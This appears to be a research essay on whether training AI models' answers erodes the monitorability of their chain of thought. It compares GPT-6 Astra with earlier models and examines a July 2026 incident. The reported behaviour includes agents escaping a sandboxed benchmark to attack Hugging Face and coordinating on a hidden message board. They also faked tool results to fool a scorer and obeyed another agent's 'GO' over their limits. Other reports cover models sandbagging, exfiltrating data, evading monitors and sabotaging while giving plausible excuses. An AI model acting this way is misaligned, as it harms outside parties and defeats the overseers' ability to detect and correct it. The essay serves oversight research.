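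OpenAI treated the low scores as good news because a model that cannot follow an instruction to reason in lowercase probably cannot keep an incriminating plan out of its reasoning either. But controllability is only an ability, and a high score does not mean that a model hides anything unprompted. A low score also gives limited protection against spillover, because training changes what the model tends to write even if it cannot follow instructions about its reasoning.

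### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Much of this pattern reversed in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released that September. OpenAI reported the figures below in the model's system card, which also included tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability, traces of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
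| Controllability on AISI's test | Not given | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of maths solved without written reasoning (AISI) | Not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI compared traces of similar length because short ones are easier to control. Suppose a trace of about 1,000 tokens contains 50 sentences, and the model has the same independent chance of obeying the instruction in each. To comply throughout 60.9% of traces, Astra would have to obey in 99.0% of sentences, since 0.99^50 is about 0.61. The same calculation gives 96.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.2% for GPT-5.5, so a fairly small gain in reliability per sentence can produce a very large gain in the score. At Astra's rate, fewer than 1% of traces with 500 sentences would comply throughout.

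Whether monitorability fell depended on what the monitor could read. A monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, and one that read everything generally did worse too. But a monitor that read only actions and answers did better on Astra.

In two of the tests, that improvement was an artefact of the monitor making more mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol. In two others, the improvement was real. Astra's answers acknowledged the patient's opinion in a set of health questions, and an encoded hint in a set of science questions, more often than its predecessor's did.

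When OpenAI instructed the models to evade monitoring, Astra was also significantly better at it than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Shorter reasoning as a cause and as a symptom

OpenAI attributed most of the loss to Astra's shorter reasoning, including more traces that were empty or nearly empty. Length alone can lower an average. Suppose long traces score 0.8 and short ones 0.4 for both models. If 80% of the older model's traces are long, its average is 0.72. If only 40% of the newer model's are, its average is 0.56, even though the newer model is no harder to monitor at either length.

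This does not rule out answer training as a cause, because spillover can itself make reasoning shorter. If penalties on answers teach a model to leave a candid paragraph out of its reasoning, the reasoning loses that content and also gets shorter. Comparing traces of equal length would then remove part of the effect it was meant to detect. A developer needs both the overall score, which shows what a monitor will face in practice, and the score at equal length, which shows whether a given amount of text has become less informative.

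At equal length, Astra still scored lower on two tests, one involving destructive actions and the other using health questions that included a patient's opinion. In both, what the researchers added to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that seemed independent of the addition. On short traces in the impossible coding tasks, Astra also described its workarounds more euphemistically than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says this is not necessarily deliberate but is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning. Spillover from answer training could have the same effect, because a model that learns to describe its conduct tactfully in answers might also do so in its reasoning.

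### Whether the pattern looks like spillover

In the 2025 experiments with small models, the penalised content became rarer in both the answers and the reasoning. On the health questions, by contrast, Astra's answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often, while its reasoning remained less revealing than its predecessor's. A penalty on acknowledging such influences would have made the answers less open too, so it is unlikely to have caused the decline on that test.

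Honesty training does not fit the results well either. It should favour more open reasoning, but only Astra's answers became more open. This suggests that spillover in either direction was weak in Astra, or that something stronger outweighed it. Astra may simply have learned to respond politely to a patient's opinion, which it can do without working out in its reasoning how much the opinion influenced its answer.

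The newer results still differ strikingly from those of 2025. In the December study, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way. A monitor learned more when it could read the reasoning before the reply than when it could read only the reply. OpenAI concluded that the models were not forthcoming with users but revealed more in their reasoning. The two studies' questions differed, so the results cannot establish a trend, but the newer ones give less reason to assume that models are always more candid in their reasoning than in their replies.

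Astra's reasoning still includes some awkward subjects. In a simulation built from OpenAI employees' coding tasks, it showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests by the safety group Apollo Research, the rate at a high reasoning setting was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. During Astra's training, OpenAI also saw a slight increase in reasoning about how the model would be graded or monitored, though this varied between datasets. If answer training were removing everything a grader might dislike, these remarks would probably have become rarer.

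Nobody knows how often each model recognised a test without writing so. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 4% of the simulated tasks as tests and mentioned it in 70% of those cases, so that it wrote about being tested in 2.8% of all tasks. Astra would reach 9.6% if it recognised 30% and mentioned it in 32% of those cases. It would then write about being tested more than three times as often as Sol, but would leave 68% of the tests it recognised unmentioned, compared with 30% for Sol.

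### Less need to write things down

The best-supported cause of the decline is that newer models can do more without writing any chain of thought. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning, Astra could still do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models could. Some of these tasks required an immediate number, so the model could not have moved its working into the answer.

AISI's later work supports the same conclusion. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which covers the institute's tests of frontier models before their release, reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that Astra can solve maths problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about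 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. Both figures are higher than those in Astra's system card, but the increase is similar, between sixfold and ninefold.

Better pretraining probably accounts for part of this. Developers measure it with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability of the actual next token)

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it 1/6 has a perplexity of 6. In their November 2026 lifecycle study, Pachocki and colleagues linked pretraining improvements such as lower perplexity to no-reasoning capability, and draganover collected further evidence of a strong correlation. One likely reason is that predicting difficult text well sometimes requires a model to work out the next step of an argument internally, and it can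 later use the same skill to answer questions.

This explanation fits several of Astra's results. A model that needs fewer written steps will write shorter reasoning, and shorter reasoning explains most of the fall in Astra's scores. The explanation also fits the finding that Astra's long calculations remained visible when a task required them. It doesn't explain why, on two tests, Astra's reasoning was as long as its predecessor's but less informative.

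No-reasoning capability and answer training can also reinforce each other, because spillover can do more damage once a model no longer needs its written steps. Suppose monitorability starts at 0.70, and stronger no-reasoning capability alone would lower it to 0.65, answer penalties alone to 0.68, and both together to 0.50. Removing the penalties would then recover 0.15 of the 0.20 loss, and removing the extra capability would recover 0.18, so either could truthfully be called the cause of most of the decline. The useful question for a developer is how much monitorability it would recover by changing the factor it can control.

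Recurrent depth is one architectural change that could increase a model's no-reasoning capability. An ordinary language model passes its internal state through each layer once before it produces a token, so a model with 60 layers has 60 steps of computation per token. A looped model sends the state through the same layers several times, and four passes would give it 240 steps before any text appears. draganover cites a press report that Astra has a looped design. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture did not cause the rise in Astra's controllability, but that statement doesn't cover no-reasoning capability, which the company's lifecycle study found some architectural changes do improve. How much recurrence contributed to the fall in Astra's monitorability is not publicly known, but any contribution would have occurred regardless of how the company graded answers.

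### More control over the reasoning

OpenAI has no settled explanation for Astra's controllability. It found that controllability increased along with no-reasoning capability, which would make sense if a model can do its real work internally and so can write its reasoning text as instructed. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a desk, as the prompt had asked, and still answered a history question correctly.

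The timing of the increase also suggests another cause. Controllability rose especially during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with OpenAI's earlier models. The lifecycle study also concluded that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can both increase controllability. Yet in the March study, reinforcement learning had sharply reduced it. The open model with the tenfold drop had been trained only on maths problems, whereas companies train flagship models on a far wider mixture of tasks and rewards.

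The contents of that mixture may therefore matter more than the amount of reinforcement learning. Answer training is one possible cause of the decline. Companies reward models for following detailed instructions about the format, tone and content of their answers. Since the same weights produce the reasoning, a model that gets better at obeying "do not mention this" in its answers could get better at obeying it in its reasoning. This would be a form of parametric spillover that transfers a skill instead of removing a topic. This explanation is an inference from the difference between the two studies, which also differ in model size and much else. A developer could test it by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, but including instructions about answer format in only one copy's training.

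Past answer training could also affect newer models through training on model-generated text. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones. If an earlier model had learned to leave things out of its reasoning, a later one could inherit the habit even if its developer graded nothing improperly. A commenter on the review added that such examples might teach a model that its reasoning ought to look presentable, whether or not the earlier model had anything to hide. A study that sorts causes by training stage would attribute this effect to generated data, even though it began with answer grading of an earlier model.

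AISI's results, as reported by 凤凰网科技, suggest that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but struggle to keep doing so when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. AISI limited the finding to models given explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

### Reasoning that is also communication

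Another possible cause is that models mix reasoning into supervised messages, as Pachocki describes. This would put pressure on reasoning without any spillover, because a grader who scores such a message also scores the plan in it. Suppose an agent used to do 10% of its planning in messages and the rest in private reasoning, and now does 40% in messages. A developer that still grades only messages would have quadrupled the share of planning under direct pressure without changing its rules. The private reasoning would also look emptier because it would contain less of the planning.

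Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a similar explanation for the difference he sees between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's. He believes Anthropic's models do not distinguish strongly between the space for thinking and the output, and sometimes think in the output. If so, training that grades the output would also affect their reasoning. He also suspects that in some examples used early in training, a model clearly reasoned about something but wrote nothing about it. He thinks such pressure mostly changes how inclined a model is to write down its thoughts, and has less effect on whether it needs to. The pretraining explanation has the opposite emphasis, since it holds that the need to write disappears first.

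AISI found Astra's reasoning compressed but mostly understandable in tests with a single exchange, and had preliminary evidence that it became harder to read in the later turns of longer tasks. This fits Greenblatt's guess, because reasoning and communication mix most in longer tasks. But longer tasks also give a model more chance to develop its own shorthand, so this evidence alone doesn't favour either cause.

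### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

Two companies have unintentionally run something close to an experiment. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders could see the reasoning during part of the reinforcement learning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. A new automated system for detecting such errors found the problem, which affected fewer than 3.8% of samples in the most affected models and did not affect GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability.

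OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that the monitorability score was unaffected.

Redwood Research reviewed an early draft and mostly agreed. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the discovery would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was effects too rare for the tests to detect. In the review's example, 0.1% of the responses shown to the grader mention a misaligned goal, and the grader lowers the score only for those. The grader was shown 1.5% of the responses in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training, so about 15 in every million would be penalized. The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently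 because of a multiplication error. The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while its average monitorability stayed the same.

Even so few penalties could matter because a frontier training run is enormous. The reviewer guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If access to the reasoning changed the grade in 1% of the affected 1.5%, 1.5 billion tokens would still have been under pressure, more than in almost any published study of how quickly reinforcement learning damages reasoning. OpenAI ran its own experiments, nearly all with more affected samples than the released models, and found no substantial change in various properties of the reasoning. This convinced the reviewer about the properties OpenAI had tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but the reviewer thought that rare remarks about misaligned goals might respond differently.

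A model that had lost such remarks might still be easy to monitor when it did something harmful, because it would probably have to write about the action. The loss would mainly affect researchers trying to learn the model's goals, and later models trained on its outputs could also omit such remarks. The reviewer put the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%.

At Anthropic, the error that exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes was larger but has produced less evidence. Redwood Research thinks the error significantly reduces confidence in the model's reasoning but does not measure a loss. One of its readers quoted a passage saying that the error was confined to tasks involving graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and technology problems. The reader wondered whether Anthropic's models would differ on software tasks, which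 the error had not affected. If reasoning had become less informative only in the exposed areas, the exposure would be a likely cause. If it had declined equally in exposed and unexposed areas, either the effect had spread or something else was responsible.

These accidents are evidence about direct pressure on reasoning, but only weak evidence about answer training. In the earlier worked example, the push towards bland reasoning was proportional to the difference in average reward between bland and candid reasoning. Suppose a grader takes 0.4 off the reward for candid reasoning when it can see the reasoning, which happens in only 1.5% of episodes. Averaged over all of training, the difference is 0.4 × 0.015 = 0.006. If the reasoning is exposed in 8% of episodes, the difference is 0.032.

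Companies grade answers in far more episodes than that. If half of all episodes include such a grade, and candid reasoning lowers it by 0.05 on average, the average difference across all episodes is 0.025. This is about four times the pressure in the first case, even though no grader saw the reasoning. Answer training could therefore do real harm despite OpenAI's finding of no clear harm at the lower level. It could also do none, because in many tasks candid reasoning may not lower the grade at all.

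The kind of pressure matters as well as the amount. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes experiments in which models had to plant a backdoor in code or track coin flips, under different pairs of rewards for the reasoning and the output. The effect on monitoring depended on how the two rewards interacted. Rewarding the reasoning could make it more transparent if the model had to do the right computation to produce the rewarded text. Accidentally rewarding reasoning that looks careful might therefore do less damage than deliberately penalizing answers in which the model admits to cheating.

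The accidents do show that direct grading is a poor explanation for the decline in Astra. GPT-5.4 Thinking had its reasoning directly graded, yet the sharp rise in controllability came with later models. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of reasoning. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that inheritance from earlier models and spillover from graded outputs both affect monitorability more than the accident did. It warns activists and company staff not to focus too much on the rule against grading reasoning, since following it may not be enough.

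### The missing comparison

No published study appears to isolate answer training in a frontier model. Astra's system card compares finished models, and the December 2025 study follows monitorability through two whole training runs. The lifecycle study comes closer because it examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and generated data separately. However, its summary treats reinforcement learning as a single factor, which covers both rewards for solving a maths problem and penalties for an impolite answer. The study also measures no-reasoning capability and controllability, which Pachocki and colleagues call imperfect proxies for monitorability. AISI tests models that companies have largely finished training, so it can record a decline but cannot easily identify the stage that caused it.

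Better no-reasoning capability probably explains more of Astra's decline than answer training does. That capability grew by a large factor around the time of the decline, it predicts the shorter reasoning that OpenAI observed, and an OpenAI study has linked it to pretraining. The evidence for answer training is a mechanism proven in small models, some loss that remains when comparing reasoning of equal length, and a rise in controllability during reinforcement learning that nobody has fully explained. The timing does not rule out answer training, because OpenAI changed its grading for Astra as part of its alignment work. Answer training's share of the decline could be anywhere from close to nothing to quite large.

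A developer could narrow this range by training two copies of one pretrained model on the same tasks and applying the usual grading of answers for harmlessness, honesty and style to only one. It would then compare the copies at equal task performance, both overall and at equal length of reasoning. To detect a fall from 80% to 75% in the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches, it would need about 1,100 cases of misbehaviour from each copy. Ideally, it would also repeat the training of each copy several times, because chance differences between runs could be as large as that fall. A flagship model without safety training would be dangerous to keep, especially one as good at hacking as Astra, so the developer might use a smaller model from the same family, or reduce the penalties in the comparison copy instead of removing them.

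An easier check would be to run the monitorability suite on saved versions of the model from just before and just after each stage of answer training. This couldn't separate the effect of the grades from the effect of other training in the same stage, but a sharp fall during a stage devoted mainly to style or safety would be some evidence that answer training contributes to the decline. OpenAI has already done the more demanding kind of test for at least one product. It repeated GPT-5.4 Instant's training to find out what the accidental grading of reasoning had done, and it could do the same for the deliberate grading of answers.

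## What each side of the trade buys in safety

Nobody knows how much of Astra's lost monitorability came from training its answers. Developers still have to decide how hard to train the next model's answers. That decision depends on how much such training improves behaviour and how much a monitor misses when the reasoning is less informative. The Astra release and the Hugging Face incident provide unusually detailed evidence on both.

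### How much better GPT-6 Astra behaves

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult conversations based on real use, without the filters its products use. Astra responded to harmful requests at least as safely as Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. The differences were larger when the models worked as agents.

| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a second model that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
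| Looked for a way past a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits server during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused any unintended outcome in a simulated workplace | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Made an unauthorised transaction there | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Took a destructive action there | 2.9% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
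| Obeyed malicious instructions hidden in outside content, given 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

These tests are deliberately hard, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower. Astra was also more honest than Sol about its work. On coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was missing, Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often.

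Answer training can't explain the whole improvement, because OpenAI also changed the pretraining data and taught the model its principles through worked examples. The gap also narrows when the models receive a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval. With that policy, Sol's overall rate in the simulated workplace fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and Astra's fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. Because OpenAI gives its agents this policy by default, the relevant improvement for most users is from 8.0% to 3.0%.

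Some of the good behaviour carried over to new situations. OpenAI wrote the tests with blocked commands and access restrictions after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have been trained on them. OpenAI also says it built no training tasks to imitate the off-limits server, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere in training.

### Where answer training falls short

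Pachocki uses the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 to illustrate how brittle this kind of training is. The incident began with a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the benchmark had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave each other messages on an internal software server, got onto the internet through it, and eventually broke into Hugging Face.

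Pachocki noted that the agents were restrained about manipulating people, and messages that OpenAI published show this. One agent asked the others for "CONSENT or VETO" before emailing a dataset's owner to request access. Another refused because this would be social engineering. Meanwhile, agents in the same group were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. They had learned the rule against manipulating people well, but not the more general principle of not attacking outsiders to pass a test.

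Astra is a later and better-behaved model, but it has a similar weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute gave it simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In some attempts it invented identities to deceive software developers, the kind of manipulation the agents in July had rejected. The institute could not tell how much of this behavior was due to Astra suspecting that it was in a simulation.

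Apollo Research ran a task in which a model could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. But Astra mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo did not regard its low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment.

### What reasoning adds to a record of actions

In Baker and colleagues' experiment, a monitor that read the reasoning as well as the actions caught 95% of cheating, compared with 60% for one that read only the actions. Guan and colleagues found that monitors also benefit more from extra computing power when they can read the reasoning. But the benefit of reading the reasoning varies greatly with the kind of misbehaviour.

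A monitor may not need the reasoning to catch conspicuous acts. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the off-limits server from the earlier test. When the prompt contained no mention of monitoring, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. OpenAI then told Astra that a monitor was reading only its reasoning, but didn't ask it to hide anything. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor missed more attacks, including some in which Astra wrote no reasoning. A monitor that could also see the actions caught all the attacks.

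Actions reveal this much only when the model disguises them badly. In another test, both models smuggled out the same confidential quarterly figures. Astra usually put them in encoded comments that looked out of place, while Sol used acrostics, captions and image metadata. The monitor that read only actions did better on Astra because Astra hid the figures less skilfully. A future model could write as little as Astra and disguise its actions as well as Sol.

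A monitor that reads everything can still miss sabotage if the model gives a plausible excuse. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra redirected a request to an unmonitored system while doing genuine work on a benchmark. It presented the change as a permitted, isolated test, and a specialised monitor with access to its reasoning and actions did not flag it.

Deliberate underperformance is much harder to detect from actions. When OpenAI told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the models also had instructions to hide their deliberate errors, a monitor that looked for them in the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's but few of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's general production monitor could see the full record, but it caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors, even though the specialised monitor could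 detect Sol's from its reasoning. Readable reasoning is therefore of little use unless the monitor is looking for the relevant behaviour.

On software tasks, the general monitor caught less than half of Astra's deliberate underperformance, and only 2.1% when OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. Research covered in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) also suggests that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

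Actions also reveal little about whether a model suspects it is being tested, since one that behaves well because of that suspicion does the same things as one that would behave well anyway. OpenAI therefore has a monitor search the reasoning for what it calls oversight gaming, in which thoughts about being graded or watched seem to lead to the behaviour that the test was meant to measure. On the hacking test with the off-limits server, Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that its task was intentionally impossible. If Astra left the server alone because it suspected a trap, its perfect score would be much less reassuring. The reasoning is the main evidence of whether it did, though OpenAI notes that reading it cannot establish what caused the behaviour.

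### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face transcripts

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents posted for each other. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

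The agents' reasoning helped explain why they attacked. They had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the board, so they did not need to steal the answers to their tasks. This might not have been clear from the stolen credentials and private datasets alone. The agents had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and come to believe that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how this scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The agents' messages revealed some of this too, but their reasoning showed what individual agents believed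 when they decided to take part.

The reasoning also showed that agents knew they were exceeding their task. In a passage OpenAI published, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and potentially outside its intended scope. Another objected to running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as permission. A log of commands would show only a delay followed by an attack. The reasoning suggests that the agent recognised the boundary but accepted another agent's authority to cross it. OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

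At least 20% of the agents in METR's data expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool results. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". In the cases METR saw, agents who wrote about altering their transcripts were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A representative example of the worst cases was a malicious code change with a misleading description.

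The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR suggests that they may have learned they didn't need to, because OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning. It adds that they may instead have assumed this from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge of how scorers work. If the first explanation is right, the rule against grading reasoning helped preserve the evidence that investigators later relied on.

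METR warns that its account may be too charitable to the agents. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. One reviewer described the malicious code change without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. METR says it could not rule out deliberate deception by the reviewers. OpenAI also set the dates and questions that the investigation covered, though METR says its report notes any redactions important to its conclusions.

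Readable reasoning might also have stopped the attack. OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on these evaluations, but it later concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic for a new kind of attack, because OpenAI made its monitors better at recognising this behaviour while investigating it. Other defences could also have helped. A separate system that reviews commands would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a test that OpenAI created afterwards, using ChatGPT's system prompt and software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

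OpenAI used its reasoning monitors on earlier training and traced some of the behaviour to a run that contributed to the research model. Elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during that run. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package broke into the testing interface, copied the original and earned a high reward. Its reasoning included a brief question about whether this was allowed. Readable reasoning can therefore help a developer find and correct the rewards that teach a model to misbehave.

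### Fewer flags or a weaker monitor?

Developers also use the reasoning to judge whether their safety training worked, so the two sides of the trade are hard to measure separately. To compare Astra with Sol in realistic conditions, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had each model continue from there, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

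Sol received 73 flags at level 3 and Astra received 34, which is 53% fewer. Neither received any at level 4. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. But OpenAI says it identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's reasoning is less informative than Sol's, so more of Astra's misbehaviour may have gone undetected. If both models did something serious in 100 of the tasks, a monitor that caught 73% of Sol's cases and 34% of Astra's would produce the same figures.

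The table shows how the real change in behaviour depends on how well the monitor detected Astra's misbehaviour compared with Sol's.

| Detection rate for Astra, as a share of the rate for Sol | Real change in serious misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| 100% | 53% fall |
| 80% | 42% fall |
| 60% | 22% fall |
| 47% | No change |
| 40% | 16% rise |

Astra's reasoning is short and sometimes euphemistic, which suggests that the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour. Excluding tasks in which either model mentioned being tested leaves a fall of about 57%, but this cannot correct for misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

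Other evidence makes it unlikely that weaker detection explains the whole fall in serious flags. Milder flags, at levels 1 and 2, fell by 30%, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. These mostly concern acts such as overstating success. Without informative reasoning, a monitor should find such acts harder to spot than the deletion of someone's data, so if weaker detection were the only cause, milder flags should have fallen at least as steeply as serious ones. Euphemistic reasoning might have led the monitor to rate some serious acts as mild, but Astra had more than 7,000 mild flags, so a few dozen extra would barely change the total. Flags for searching for credentials also became more common, which a general loss of detection would not explain.

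The best evidence comes from tests that record what the models did, because these don't depend on a model admitting anything in its reasoning. Astra got around restrictions 70% less often than Sol and, with the default policy, caused 63% fewer unintended outcomes in the simulated workplace. These results come from different situations, so they cannot confirm the 53% figure, but an improvement of between a fifth and a half would be consistent with them and still allow for a weaker monitor.

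An easy check would be to remove the reasoning from the 107 flagged cases and give a monitor only the actions. If it still flagged nearly all of them, serious misbehaviour on these tasks would be visible without the reasoning, and Astra's terse style would have hidden little of it. OpenAI could then run this actions-only monitor on all the tasks to look for cases the original monitor missed.

The same problem affects another of OpenAI's comparisons. On the hacking test, 43% of a sample of Sol's transcripts included speculation about contacting other agents, compared with under 4% of Astra's. Astra may have been less inclined to contact them, or it may only have written about it less. The models' behaviour shows that at least part of the difference is real, because both almost always found the planted message board, but Sol engaged with it in 84% of attempts and Astra in 27%.

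### Comparing undetected harm

A simple formula puts better behaviour and better detection on the same scale:

expected undetected harm = rate of misbehaviour × chance of being missed × severity

If catching an act prevents its harm and severity stays the same, more answer training reduces harm when it lowers the rate of misbehaviour by a larger factor than it raises the chance that a monitor misses it. The first assumption is often too optimistic for a fast-moving agent. In the simulated workplace with the default policy, the rate fell from 8.0% for Sol to 3.0% for Astra, a factor of about 2.7. If a monitor missed 10% of Sol's cases, it could miss up to 27% of Astra's before undetected harm increased. If it already missed 40% of Sol's, Astra would be the safer model even if the monitor caught none of its cases. Developers with good monitors therefore have the most to lose from less readable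 reasoning.

The calculation changes when some misbehaviour shows up only in the reasoning. Suppose a developer can train answers lightly or fully. With light training, a model does something visibly wrong in 100 of every million tasks. Full training reduces this to 20, and a monitor of actions misses 5% in both cases. The model also deliberately underperforms in 10 of every million tasks. Full training reduces this only to 8, because graders rarely recognise it, but raises the share that the monitor misses from 10% to 80%. If a visible case has a severity of 1 and a hidden case a severity of *s*, the undetected harm per million tasks is:

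light training = 100 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.1 × *s* = 5 + *s*

full training = 20 × 0.05 + 8 × 0.8 × *s* = 1 + 6.4*s*

Light training becomes better than full training when *s* rises above about 0.74. The next table extends the example to all four views, using two assumptions. One is that separating answer training from the reasoning keeps every benefit of full training while the monitor still misses only 10% of hidden cases. The other, which applies to the view that developers should rely less on reasoning, is that another method misses 15% of hidden cases.

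| Approach | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1 | *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train fully and accept the loss | 4.2 | 7.4 | 65 |
| Separate the two kinds of training | 1.4 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Train lightly to stay within a limit | 5.5 | 6 | 15 |
| Train fully and use another method | 1.6 | 2.2 | 13 |

These numbers are invented, and the rate of hidden misbehaviour is the hardest to estimate. OpenAI can instruct a model to underperform to test whether a monitor would detect it, but this doesn't measure how often the model would underperform without being instructed to.

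Greater capability is likely to raise *s*, because a model that secretly does poor safety research can do far more harm than a chatbot that deliberately fails a quiz. This strengthens the case for protecting the reasoning, but more capable models also need to write less of their reasoning down, which weakens the protection. If the monitor missed 80% of hidden cases even with light training, light training would score 5 + 8*s*, or 85 at *s* = 10, and full training would be better at every level of severity.

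Accepting some loss of readable reasoning is therefore the best choice when most serious misbehaviour is visible in actions, or when answer training also prevents hidden misbehaviour. At *s* = 10, full training would do better than light training only if it reduced hidden cases from 10 to fewer than 1.75 per million. Astra's more honest reports suggest that training can reduce some deception, but they come from tests in which graders could check the truth.

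Separation does best in the table because the example assumes it works perfectly. If it achieved only half of full training's improvement in behaviour, its score at *s* = 10 would be 12, still slightly better than light training. The near-total loss of reward in the 2025 hint experiment suggests it might achieve none, in which case it would be no safer than light training and would cost more to run.

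Limiting safety training on answers works best when hidden misbehaviour is serious, lighter training keeps the reasoning informative, and the alternatives are not ready. The example leaves out the repairs that readable reasoning makes possible, which favour a limit. It also leaves out the harm that visible misbehaviour causes before anyone can stop it, which favours more answer training.

Relying less on reasoning makes sense if the reasoning will become uninformative anyway or if another method can find what the reasoning used to reveal. At *s* = 10, that method would have to catch more than about 82% of hidden cases to do better than light training with readable reasoning. OpenAI's general monitor, which reads both reasoning and actions, caught almost none of the deliberate errors on dangerous subjects. A replacement would therefore need to find evidence that this monitor missed, perhaps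 in the model's activations.
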